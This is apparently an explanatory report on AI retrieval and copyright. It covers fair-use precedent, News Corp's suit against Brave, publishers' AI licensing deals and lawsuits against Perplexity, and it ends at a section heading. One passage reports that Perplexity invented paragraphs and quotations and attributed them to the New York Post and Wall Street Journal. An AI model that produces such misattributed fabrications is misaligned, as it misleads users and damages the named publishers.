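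Courts have tried to avoid this circularity in several ways. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's researcher had photocopied eight articles from a scientific journal for his files. Publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy, and the Second Circuit counted the lost fees against Texaco. It considered only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", so that a copyright owner couldn't invent a market for the lawsuit. It also reasoned that copying is easier to excuse when there is no practical way to pay for it.

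Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he found the reasoning circular. Twenty-four years later he wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *TVEyes*, which relied heavily on lost licence fees. He reasoned that TVEyes's clients were paying well for clips, so the clips were valuable and TVEyes should have been willing to pay Fox for them. The clients' payments are direct evidence of demand, and News Corp had similar evidence in Brave's 2023 price list, where results with extra excerpts cost more. But demand alone doesn't resolve the circularity, because people would also pay for material that the law lets them use for free if they had no other way to get it.

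Other courts settle the purpose of the use first. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a licence. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the posters' owner couldn't count the lost licence fee as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both took this approach to AI training. Bibas did count a potential market for training data in *Ross*, but he had also decided that Ross's use wasn't transformative, which makes the decisions easier to reconcile.

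The effect of the Third Circuit's decision is less clear. Mills reported that the court had ruled against fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, and rests on direct competition and the similar purpose of the two products.

Ninth Circuit precedent partly supported News Corp. In *Los Angeles News Service v. KCAL-TV* (1997), a television station broadcast a copy of footage of a beating during the 1992 riots after the news agency refused to license it. The Ninth Circuit overturned a ruling for the station, noting that it had used the footage for the same purpose the agency sold it for. *Perfect 10* favoured Brave. Perfect 10 had begun selling small versions of its photographs for mobile phones, but the court called the harm hypothetical because nobody had shown that people were using Google's small copies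 instead.

The licensing fees would probably have mattered if the judge had first found that Brave's excerpts served much the same purpose as licensed articles, but would have mattered little otherwise. Even then, News Corp's licences would have been good evidence of harm only if they covered the same kind of use. An AI company might sign a deal to get a reliable feed, an archive, or protection from a lawsuit, so the total price wouldn't show what it would have paid for a few paragraphs at a time.

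### How answering differs from training

Alsup and Chhabria accepted training as fair use largely because a model uses books to learn how to write new text. In retrieval, the model works from an article it has just received, so Alsup's comparison with a well-read author doesn't fit very well. A closer comparison is a research assistant who photocopies a newspaper's report each morning for an employer to rewrite.

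In May 2025, the US Copyright Office took a similar view in its pre-publication report *Generative AI Training*. It thought some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered RAG less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges the works it retrieves, such as news articles, rather than just linking to them. This was probably the most useful official statement News Corp could have cited, but judges are free to disagree with it, and it concerned what AI systems write for their users. Brave would have said that it only supplied search results and that its customers were responsible for the answers.

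A retrieval service can limit the excerpt, name the source and add a link. These steps are hard to take with a sentence that a model has learned from millions of documents. A carefully limited retrieval service could therefore be easier to defend than training, even if retrieval as usually practiced is harder.

Judges had made little progress on the question by the time the News Corp case ended. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers sued Cohere, a Brave customer, over word-for-word copies and summaries of their articles. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they conveyed only facts. Judge Colleen McMahon, in New York, refused in November 2025, finding it plausible that some summaries followed the articles' wording and structure closely enough to infringe.

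McMahon decided whether the publishers could continue with the case, but did not rule on fair use. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* counted three cases in which judges had considered similar requests, with mixed results. None had decided whether a summary that resembles an article could still be fair use. The piece suggested that it might be, because AI summary tools automate and change the process of searching. Brave's argument is similar.

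### The easier and harder parts to defend

Brave's public search engine and its index would have been the easiest to defend, because the binding decision in *Perfect 10* supports them and readers never see the copies in the index. The anonymous crawler was the main weakness.

A small search engine that buys short snippets through Brave's cheaper Data for Search plan and shows them beside links is using them as Google does. Use of the same snippets by a media-monitoring company would be riskier, because Meltwater was in that business and lost its fair use defense. Brave sold to both kinds of customer on the same terms, so whether fair use protected the sales might have depended on the buyer.

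It is harder to say whether fair use would have protected Brave's summaries. A summary that combines facts from several articles in new words may not infringe copyright, in which case Brave wouldn't need fair use. The version of the Summarizer that condensed a single press article carried more legal risk, because a reader could treat its summary as a shorter edition of that article.

The extra-alternate snippets would have been hard to defend. Brave's argument that chatbots only extract facts might have persuaded a judge where the excerpts were brief, but it would have become less convincing as they grew longer, because extracting one date doesn't require a third of the article. Brave could have improved its position by blocking part of every page, as Google did with books, but its results would then have been less useful to paying customers.

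A customer that bought the plan with storage rights and trained a model on the results might have had a good fair-use defence of its own under *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Brave would still have had to justify selling text for customers to keep, and neither judge had considered a company that supplied other people's writing for training.

Returning almost all of an article would have been the hardest to justify on any plan, because it goes far beyond what *Authors Guild* allowed and gives the customer what the publisher sells. Brave might have lost on the Post article and kept most of its business if that result was a rare accident. But if customers could routinely get such results, the article would have undermined Brave's entire claim that the API was a search tool.

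## What do AI companies pay News Corp for its journalism?

OpenAI and Meta together pay News Corp roughly $100 million a year, according to figures from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is about 1% of News Corp's revenue, but much more than most publishers get from AI companies.

### The OpenAI deal

News Corp and OpenAI announced their agreement on 22 May 2024. It lets OpenAI display News Corp's articles in answers to users' questions and use them "to enhance its products", according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The announcement doesn't mention training, but enhancing products could include it, and Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) describes the deal as covering use of the articles in OpenAI's language models.

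OpenAI gets current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, the New York Post, The Times, The Sun, The Australian and other titles. The deal excludes News Corp's other businesses, such as the book publisher HarperCollins.

The announcement gave no price and described the agreement only as "multi-year". The Journal valued it at more than $250 million over five years, or more than $50 million a year on average. Some of that may not be cash, because reported totals can include benefits such as the use of OpenAI's technology, which Axios and several other publishers get as part of their deals.

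### The Meta deal

The Journal broke the news of the Meta deal in early March 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta would pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to the Journal report quoted in Roush (2026), *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*. Meta can retrieve new articles to answer its users' questions and train its models on other material, such as the archives. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reported that both companies confirmed the deal but did not disclose its terms.

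"Up to" means that $50 million is the most Meta would pay, though some later accounts, including Tani's, gave it as the price. Nobody has reported what would make Meta pay less. The deal covers only News Corp's American and British content, whereas OpenAI's includes the Australian newspapers. If Meta pays the full amount, it pays about as much as OpenAI does for fewer titles.

The Journal is well placed to learn what its parent company earns, but News Corp benefits when other AI companies and judges believe its articles are worth a high price. No outside source has confirmed either figure.

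### Google and the deals still to come

News Corp negotiated a series of licensing agreements with Google before it signed with OpenAI, according to Tani, who gave no dates or sums. In the spring of 2024, The Information reported that Google had reached an agreement with News Corp, which the Columbia Journalism Review counted among the technology industry's AI-related deals. News Corp doesn't seem to treat Google as a major buyer of its journalism for AI, since it named only OpenAI and Meta as its AI partners in its counterclaims against Brave and in its annual results two weeks later.

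News Corp has said for some time that more deals are close. In the week of the Meta deal, chief executive Robert Thomson told an investor conference that talks on further AI arrangements were at "an advanced stage" and added, "You won't have too long to wait", according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). Five months later he still described "advanced discussions with several other companies". News Corp and Brave ended their case in December on undisclosed terms, which may include a licence.

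### How much the deals matter to News Corp

News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to 30 June 2026. Two deals worth $50 million a year each would come to 1.1% of that. The actual share was probably lower, because Meta signed only four months before the year ended. If both companies pay in even instalments, News Corp would have received about $67 million, or 0.7%.

News Corp also owns property websites and a book publisher, so a fairer comparison is with Dow Jones and News Media, the two divisions that contain its newspapers. Their combined revenue was $4.72 billion, and $100 million would be about 2% of that.

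The deals probably matter more to profit than to revenue, because News Corp has already paid to produce the articles and selling them again costs little. If nearly all of the $100 million were profit, it would equal about an eighth of the $802 million the two divisions earned before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It would also be close to the $139 million earned by the whole News Media division, which includes the New York Post and the group's British and Australian newspapers.

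No one can check these estimates against News Corp's accounts, because the company counts licensing fees as part of "circulation and subscription" revenue, along with what readers pay. News Corp (2025) told investors that "digital and AI-related revenues" had bolstered its growth, and it mentioned higher content licensing revenue in both divisions in its 2026 results. At News Media, circulation and subscription revenue rose by $57 million in the year. Exchange rates accounted for $43 million of the increase, and News Corp attributed the rest to higher prices, licensing and new British subscribers, partly offset by a decline in print sales.

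### "Woo and sue"

Thomson calls his policy towards AI companies "woo and sue". *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump* (Walen, 2026) summarised his explanation to shareholders that November: News Corp seeks partnerships with companies that respect where content comes from, and takes action against those it believes are stealing on a large scale.

In March 2026 Thomson gave the commercial reasoning behind the policy. "We're essentially an input company," he said, and compared journalism to the semiconductors, data centres and energy that AI companies also have to buy. He thought AI mainly threatened "output companies", presumably businesses whose finished products a model could make instead.

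Like semiconductors, journalism is an input to AI products, since a chatbot can't report this morning's news unless somebody has gathered it. But a crawler can copy a published newspaper article for almost nothing, which it can't do with a semiconductor, and rivals can lawfully repeat the article's facts. Publishers can therefore charge for journalism only if they can stop unlicensed copying or make it risky.

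The lawsuits are meant to make AI companies more likely to pay for licences by making them expect to be sued if they don't. News Corp can also cite the licences in court as evidence of a market that copying harms, although judges disagree about how much such evidence should count.

So far News Corp has licensed its articles to two of the largest AI developers and fought two much smaller companies, Perplexity and Brave. The larger companies may have been more willing to pay, and they can more easily afford to. A publisher also has good reason to avoid a long lawsuit against a very rich opponent.

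In August 2026 Thomson extended the threat to the customers of companies like Brave, saying that clients of "crass kleptomaniacs" should know they were "patently in possession of stolen goods". Katz (2026), in *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*, understood this as a warning that News Corp might sue them as well. Thomson's statement was legally imprecise, since merely having an infringing copy is not infringement, but a customer that copied the text into its own system or displayed it to users could face a claim. The threat also made commercial sense, because a customer that feared a lawsuit had a reason to buy from News Corp instead.

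### What other publishers get

Few publishers or AI companies disclose what a deal is worth. The table lists some of the larger deals with known or reported values. Informa, a business information company, and Reddit, a discussion website, are not newspaper publishers, but both sold text to AI developers.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Value | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Training |
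| Informa and Microsoft | May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Improving AI systems, research tools |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million over five years | Answers to users, improving products |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Summaries and excerpts, training |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Answers to users, training |

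The Wall Street Journal also reported the figure for The New York Times. That figure covers one newspaper company, including its recipes and sports site The Athletic, while News Corp licenses more than a dozen titles, so News Corp's higher price doesn't show that AI companies value its articles more.

Many other publishers have signed deals without a published price. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, agreed in December 2023 to let OpenAI train on its articles, including paywalled ones, and summarise them in ChatGPT. The Financial Times followed in April 2024 with a deal for its current journalism and archive. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, at most a tenth of what News Corp got.

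The deals also differ in what they permit. Le Monde's agreement with Perplexity covers answers but not training. According to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*, The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI doesn't mention training. In July 2026 the Australian publisher Nine let Microsoft's Copilot show headlines, snippets and summaries that direct readers to Nine's websites. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) described the price as undisclosed. These narrower deals are closer to what Brave sold than a licence for both answers and training would be, but their prices aren't known.

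The number of AI companies paying for news is still growing. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had made a deal with the Associated Press, after relying on fair use for years while its rivals paid.

### Payment by use

Most of the early deals paid publishers a fixed sum no matter how often a chatbot used their work. Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc., called his company's OpenAI deal "all you can eat". He contrasted it with the "a la carte" marketplace that Microsoft was building, where AI companies pay for each use of an article. He said he was happy with either.

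Other companies have tried versions of the same idea:

- Amazon pays Reach, the publisher of Britain's Daily Mirror, according to how much its Nova model and Alexa assistant use the company's journalism.
- Perplexity set up a pool of $42.5 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It divides the money by how often people visit a publisher's pages in its Comet browser, how often those pages appear in the browser's AI search results, and how often its AI agent uses them.
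- ProRata, a startup with its own AI search engine, estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and shares half of its revenue among them.

Payment by use moves the risk to the publisher, which earns little if few people ask about the subjects it covers. The amount also depends on the AI company's count of uses. But Reach's chief executive said the Amazon deal gave his company more control and a clearer view of how Amazon used its articles.

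Under payment per crawl, a website charges a crawler each time it requests a page. The internet company Cloudflare began testing such a system in July 2025. It would not have solved News Corp's problem with Brave very well, because a website has to recognise a crawler before it can charge for access, and Brave's did not identify itself. Even if Brave had paid, it could have copied an article once and sold excerpts from it thousands of times. To earn anything from those sales, News Corp would have needed to charge for each use or set a high price for the first copy.

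### Who gets left out

Individual deals often go to large publishers, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Press Gazette's list consists mostly of national newspapers, news agencies and big magazine groups. The amounts vary widely. In early 2024 Google was reportedly paying a few small independent publishers a five-figure annual sum to test an AI platform. News Corp's reported income from OpenAI is at least 500 times as large.

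Language and location seem to matter too. When Indian publishers joined a lawsuit against OpenAI in January 2025, they complained that the company had signed partners in other countries but none in India.

There are good reasons to expect a gap in deals between large and small publishers, though lists of announced deals probably exaggerate it because a local newspaper's small contract may never make the news. Negotiating with a local newspaper can take as much of a lawyer's time as negotiating with a national one, and the AI company gets far fewer articles. A small publisher is also less able to sue. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warned that such agreements could reduce the variety of media by squeezing out publishers without one.

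Smaller publishers have tried to solve this by negotiating together. The News/Media Alliance has arranged licences with the AI companies ProRata and Bria that its members can opt into. More than 500 publications had signed up with ProRata by June 2025, but each may receive little, because they split half of a startup's revenue. Large publishers have less reason to take part. The parent company of the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith led an earlier attempt to form a bargaining coalition, which collapsed because the members' business interests conflicted.

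### Did Brave undercut the licences?

News Corp argued that Brave weakened this market by offering AI companies a cheaper way to get the same journalism. Brave paid no reporters or editors, so it could sell excerpts for as little as $5 per thousand queries.

Meta pays at most $50 million a year, which would buy 10 billion queries at that price. The comparison is rough because the two products differ. A query returns text from many websites, and most queries would return nothing from News Corp. A News Corp licence includes the publisher's permission, which Brave can't sell, and usually archives and training rights.

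Working out what a licensee pays per use also requires knowing how often its chatbot draws on the articles. If ChatGPT used News Corp's work a billion times a year, $50 million would be five cents per use. At 10 billion uses, it would be half a cent, the same as the price of one Brave query.

A small startup that sent Brave a million queries a month would pay $60,000 a year at the list price, while News Corp's only two known AI licences are worth tens of millions. But such a startup might never have bought a licence from News Corp, in which case Brave's sale cost the publisher nothing. News Corp's argument depends on customers that could have paid for a licence but chose Brave instead.

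The public record doesn't show that this happened. Two of the customers News Corp named did buy news from other publishers. Mistral signed a deal with Agence France-Presse in January 2025, and Perplexity later made agreements with Le Monde and with Gannett, the owner of USA Today. So access to Brave's index didn't stop them from paying for journalism, although it may have reduced the price they were willing to pay or the number of publishers they dealt with.

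The Meta deal doesn't settle the question either. Brave had apparently removed News Corp's websites from its results a year earlier, so it could no longer offer Meta much of what News Corp was selling. The removal does provide a partial test, because if Brave had been replacing licences, some of its customers should have approached News Corp after March 2025. Press Gazette's list, last updated in mid-2026, shows no deal between News Corp and Perplexity, Cohere or Mistral. But News Corp was already suing Perplexity, and all three may have found the articles elsewhere or managed without them.

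Better evidence would have to come from the companies' records. Brave's logs could show which customers received News Corp's text and how often. Emails from licensing talks could show whether an AI company turned down an offer, or demanded a lower price, because it could use Brave. Now that the case is over, the next useful evidence may be the prices in News Corp's renewals with OpenAI and Meta. Those renewals are unlikely before 2029 if the reported terms are right.

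## Why are publishers suing AI search companies and their suppliers?

AI search companies use the day's news to answer questions, and publishers fear losing readers who would otherwise visit their websites. News Corp's two American newspaper companies sued one of them, Perplexity, in October 2024. The Chicago Tribune, The New York Times and CNN later sued it too. Publishers and other websites have also sued companies that supply text to AI companies, such as Brave and SerpApi, partly because one supplier can serve many AI products. By late 2026 none of these cases had produced a ruling on fair use.

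### From training to answering

The first newspaper lawsuits against AI companies were mainly about training models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles for this purpose, although it also objected to chatbots that summarised search results. A model trained on old articles competes with a newspaper's archive more than with today's edition.

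Retrieval-augmented generation competes with publishers more directly. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings said in their *Complaint* (2024) against Perplexity that their digital revenue comes mostly from subscriptions and advertisements on their websites. If someone asks a chatbot about a New York Post story instead of opening it, the Post immediately loses the advertising revenue from that visit. The Wall Street Journal loses revenue more slowly, because fewer people reach its paywall and subscribe, and some subscribers may cancel if the summaries are good enough.

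Perplexity advertised that its users could "Skip the Links". Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) singled out this slogan as what distinguished The New York Times's later case against Perplexity from complaints about training and copied text.

### How many visits do news sites lose?

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI summary above its results, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference, because Google showed them more often for long questions, and people may click less after such questions anyway. Pew counted clicks to all kinds of websites, not just news sites.

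Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news websites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. This is closer to what publishers care about, but it is weaker evidence of the cause, because Google changes its ranking system often and the comparison began in the month of a US presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high.

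Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that CNN, The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune have cited a more dramatic figure in court, that AI bots send websites over 95% less traffic than traditional search. This closely matches a figure from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI crawlers and so benefits when publishers are alarmed. The 95% figure doesn't mean that a newspaper has lost 95% of its visitors. If a thousand Google searches bring a website 100 visits and a thousand chatbot questions bring it five, the website loses 95 visits only if every question replaced a search.

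Dow Jones and NYP Holdings reported "virtually no click-through traffic" from Perplexity while it was answering about 250 million questions a month. They didn't say how many clicks they received or estimate how many of the questions were about their articles.

All of these figures concern companies that answer the public directly. Brave's Search API supplies text to other companies, so a publisher can't measure how many readers it loses because of the API without knowing what those companies did with the text.

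### Dow Jones v. Perplexity

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings wrote to Perplexity in July 2024, offering to discuss a licence. Perplexity did not reply, and the two companies sued it in New York on 21 October.

The publishers made two copyright claims against Perplexity, much like the ones they later made against Brave. They accused it of copying their articles into an index and of reproducing or summarising them in its answers. They believed it had copied hundreds of thousands of articles, some from their own websites and others from licensees' websites or "third-party search indices". They didn't name those indexes, but Brave has identified Perplexity as a customer.

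In one test, a subscriber to Perplexity's $20-a-month service asked what the Post's lead sports columnist had recently said about the New York Mets, then asked for the full text of one of the columns. Perplexity supplied it word for word. In another test, the free version gave a detailed summary of a paywalled Wall Street Journal article. Few readers would think of asking a chatbot for a whole column, so the second test is closer to ordinary use, but it is harder to prove that a summary infringes copyright.

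#### The false attributions

The third claim was about text the newspapers had never published. When asked for the full text of a Post article, Perplexity returned the first 139 words correctly, then added five invented paragraphs. When asked for key quotes from the Journal article it had just summarised, it gave several, but only one phrase in them was accurate.

Newspapers' names are trademarks, and the publishers relied on two parts of US trademark law. One forbids a false designation of origin, which here means leading readers to believe that the Post wrote or approved the invented paragraphs. The other forbids dilution, the weakening of a famous name, and doesn't require proof that anyone was confused. Neither depends on copyright's fair-use test. Perplexity also can't defend an invented quotation by arguing that facts are free to use.

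According to Bloomberg Law, Perplexity answered that citing a source doesn't suggest an affiliation with it. That is a good reply when the citation is accurate, but a weaker one when the source never printed the words. Judge Sidney Stein allowed the publisher Ziff Davis to pursue a trademark dilution claim against OpenAI over answers that used its famous names without containing its content, but he didn't decide whether the claim would succeed, as Sookman (2025) explained in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. News Corp made no trademark claim against Brave, probably because its complaint was that the text Brave supplied was accurate.

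#### The rulings so far

Perplexity first tried to have the case dismissed or moved to California, where it is based. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in August 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) explains that she did so because Perplexity had an office and engineers in New York and advertised to New Yorkers. She also rejected Perplexity's argument that the publishers had accepted a California court by agreeing to the website's user terms, since they had used the site only to investigate it.

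Failla let the publishers add ten works to the 326 they had originally listed. If each of the 336 counted as one work, the maximum statutory damages would be $50.4 million, which Perplexity could probably survive. It had raised more than $150 million by the time the publishers sued and was reportedly valued at over $3 billion. The maximum would be far higher if every article counted separately.

Perplexity's main defence is that courts have long treated "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" as fair use. Failla has not ruled on it. Most of her known decisions since August 2025 concern discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence:

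- In March 2026 she refused the publishers' request for documents on how Perplexity measures and improves its product, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.
- In April she ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs, Moreno (2026) reported.
- In July she gave the publishers access to the personal emails of two founders, Johnny Ho and Denis Yarats. MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026) noted evidence that they had used those accounts for company business.

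The logs may matter most because they could show how often real users received text from the Journal or the Post, which a publisher can't learn from its own tests.

In February 2026, Judge Failla set 19 October as the deadline for expert evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026). If that date held, the next major step is probably for one or both sides to ask her to decide fair use without a trial.

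### CNN and The New York Times

The Chicago Tribune and The New York Times sued Perplexity on consecutive days in December 2025. Both made trademark claims and copyright claims about inputs and outputs, and accused Perplexity of contributing to other people's infringement, according to Law360's *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity Over 'Verbatim' Outputs* (2025). Readers who get a product guide's recommendations from a chatbot have little reason to open the guide. As one example, the Times alleged that Perplexity had copied the recommendations, reasoning and photographs from a guide to slippers on Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-review site, IPWatchdog reported in *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025).

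Perplexity replied that its users caused any infringing answers by what they typed. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes the company calling the newspapers' tests "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. Perplexity also said the newspapers had given only 11 examples of substantially similar answers and had alleged no supporting facts for 3,234 of their 3,240 works. The newspapers amended their complaints, and in April 2026 Perplexity again moved to dismiss parts of the case. A ruling on fair use is some way off. Under the schedule the parties proposed in May, written arguments for summary judgment would start on 15 September 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NYT, Chicago Tribune, Perplexity AI submit case management plans* (2026).

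CNN sued Perplexity on 28 May 2026, alleging that it had copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items. The companies had discussed a deal the year before but couldn't agree on terms, including limits on how the chatbot would use CNN's work, according to a report quoted by Copyhype (2026). Perplexity's spokesman responded, "You can't copyright facts." That is correct, but the rule doesn't cover photographs or copied sentences. Perplexity later asked the court to narrow the case, again arguing that it isn't liable for automated replies to users' prompts, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reported.

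The Times's older case against OpenAI and Microsoft is closer to a decision. All sides asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million copied articles, while OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs. These figures could both be right, because they measure the models' input and output respectively. The US government has supported OpenAI on training. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling as of 2 November.

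A victory for OpenAI on training wouldn't necessarily help Perplexity much, since its answers depend on fresh copies of particular articles.

Google gives AI answers to far more people than Perplexity does, but publishers depend on Google for visitors. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google under competition law instead of copyright law, arguing that Google was using its power over search to make publishers supply material for AI summaries. A judge dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

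### Two kinds of supplier

Brave crawls the web itself, while SerpApi sends each customer's query to Google and copies the results page. SerpApi gets whatever excerpts Google shows, so it doesn't need to visit a newspaper's website or store its articles.

Reddit sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity in October 2025. It accused them of taking its users' posts from Google's results after Reddit had restricted direct access. Reddit said it had tested this with a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity repeated its contents within hours. On 31 July 2026 a judge in New York let most of the case continue, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The case was still active in November, when the two sides were disputing Perplexity's choice of law firm.

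Reddit's main claim relies on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to get around technical barriers protecting copyrighted works, in this case Google's defences against automated searches. The main claim isn't ordinary copyright infringement, partly because Reddit's users own what they write. Google sued SerpApi under the same law in December 2025, over the same kind of conduct. SerpApi has said that it provides only what anyone can see in a browser without logging in.

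News Corp made no claim under this law, which would have been difficult to use against Brave. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file doesn't count as getting around a barrier. Brave's crawler at least followed the rules addressed to Google, and websites sent it the pages it requested. But Brave allegedly stored whole articles, so it was more exposed than SerpApi to an ordinary copyright claim.

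### What a publisher gains by suing the supplier

Brave has said it supplies most of the ten leading language models, so an order against it could have cut off many AI products at once. Some of their makers might then have bought licences. News Corp could also put pressure on those companies without suing them, which is useful when it hopes to sign deals with them.

Evidence against a supplier is also easier to collect. A chatbot usually rewrites what it retrieves, so publishers have to craft prompts that make it repeat an article, and then face the objection that no normal user would do this. Brave's API routinely returned the original sentences. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes the same approach in the suit that The New York Times and three other newspapers brought in November 2026.

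Brave has much less money than its largest customers. A very large award might have bankrupted it before the publishers collected much. Customers could also have moved to another supplier, leaving News Corp to bring a new case.

Suing Brave carried more legal risk than suing Perplexity, because Brave runs a search engine and California's federal courts have binding decisions in favour of search engines. Perplexity is an easier target because it shows readers finished answers. News Corp had relied on this distinction in 2024, when it told the New York court that publishers had not challenged traditional search engines because those engines send readers to the original pages. If Brave had persuaded a judge that its API was just another form of search, its customers could also have cited the decision.

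### Who is liable along the chain?

Under copyright law, a party can be directly liable for its own copying or secondarily liable for someone else's. An article that reaches a chatbot through Brave is copied several times.

| Step | Who makes the copy | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and storing the page | Brave | Is copying for a search index fair use? |
| Sending excerpts through the API | Brave, in response to a customer's query | Is selling the text fair use? |
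| Giving the excerpts to a language model | The customer | Does such a brief copy count, and is it fair use? |
| Showing an answer | The customer, in response to a user's question | Does the answer repeat enough of the article's wording? |

Direct liability doesn't require knowledge or bad intent, but the defendant must have caused the copying. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that when a customer told a cable company's remote recorder to save a programme, the customer, not the company, made the copy. Perplexity's argument about users' prompts follows this reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because a television viewer picks the programme, whereas Perplexity picks the articles. Brave would also have found it hard to blame its customers, because News Corp stressed that "Brave alone decided" how much of an article to put in each snippet.

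#### Cox v. Sony

Secondary liability became much narrower in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement, not merely because it knew about it and kept providing a service. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

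A publisher would therefore struggle to hold Brave responsible for what a chatbot wrote. The API has many lawful uses, such as finding software documentation or a local shop. News Corp could have pointed out that Brave advertised its coverage of recent events and sold "rights" to use the results in AI products. But promoting a news search isn't the same as encouraging infringement, and Brave would have said it believed the use was fair.

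*Cox* was no defence to News Corp's claims, because both were about Brave's own copying. The ruling is more of a threat to the contributory claims that the Times and the Tribune had made against Perplexity three months earlier.

Vicarious liability also applies to a company that can control someone else's infringement and profits directly from it. *Cox* didn't change that rule. Brave could cut off a customer, but it didn't control how the customer's model used an excerpt, so this claim would probably have been weak too.

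#### Could a customer be liable for what it bought?

A Brave customer that made its own infringing copies is liable for them, even if it paid Brave and honestly believed Brave had the right to sell the text. That belief can reduce statutory damages.

A customer whose software passed an excerpt to a model and then discarded it would have a better case than one that stored or displayed the text. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit ruled that data kept for no more than 1.2 seconds didn't last long enough to be a copy. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) that software loaded into a computer's memory was a copy. An excerpt may stay in a model's input for several seconds, or for as long as the conversation continues, so the two decisions don't settle whether it counts as a copy.

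*Dow Jones v. Perplexity* may be the first case to decide whether a company infringes when it gets an article from a supplier instead of from the newspaper's website. Failla or a jury might have to decide this because the publishers counted copies taken from other companies' search indexes among Perplexity's infringements.

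## What do The New York Times and three other newspapers claim against Brave?

On 2 November 2026, The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News brought a very similar suit there later that day. All four newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles into its search index and selling the text to AI companies, an accusation News Corp had also made in July. They also object to two things that News Corp did not sue over: a setting in Brave's browser that lets people read subscriber-only articles for free, and Brave's blocking of newspapers' ads while selling its own.

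The Times's case is number 26-cv-9549 and the other is 26-cv-9554. The investment firm Alden Global Capital controls the three newspapers in the second case. One lawyer, Steven Lieberman, signed both complaints, and Rijo found that they share most of their wording and make the same five claims:

- direct copyright infringement, for the copies Brave makes to build its index and the copies it delivers through the Search API, its browser and its chatbot, Ask Brave;
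- contributory infringement, for encouraging its users and AI customers to infringe and supplying them with the means;
- vicarious infringement, for profiting from infringement that it could control;
- circumvention of technical protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), for the browser's paywall setting;
- unjust enrichment under New York law, for the money Brave makes by blocking the newspapers' ads and selling its own.

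The newspapers want damages, the advertising revenue Brave earned at their expense, and a court order to stop Brave's conduct. They say that conduct threatens their income from subscriptions, advertising and licensing (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

### The 1,291-word test

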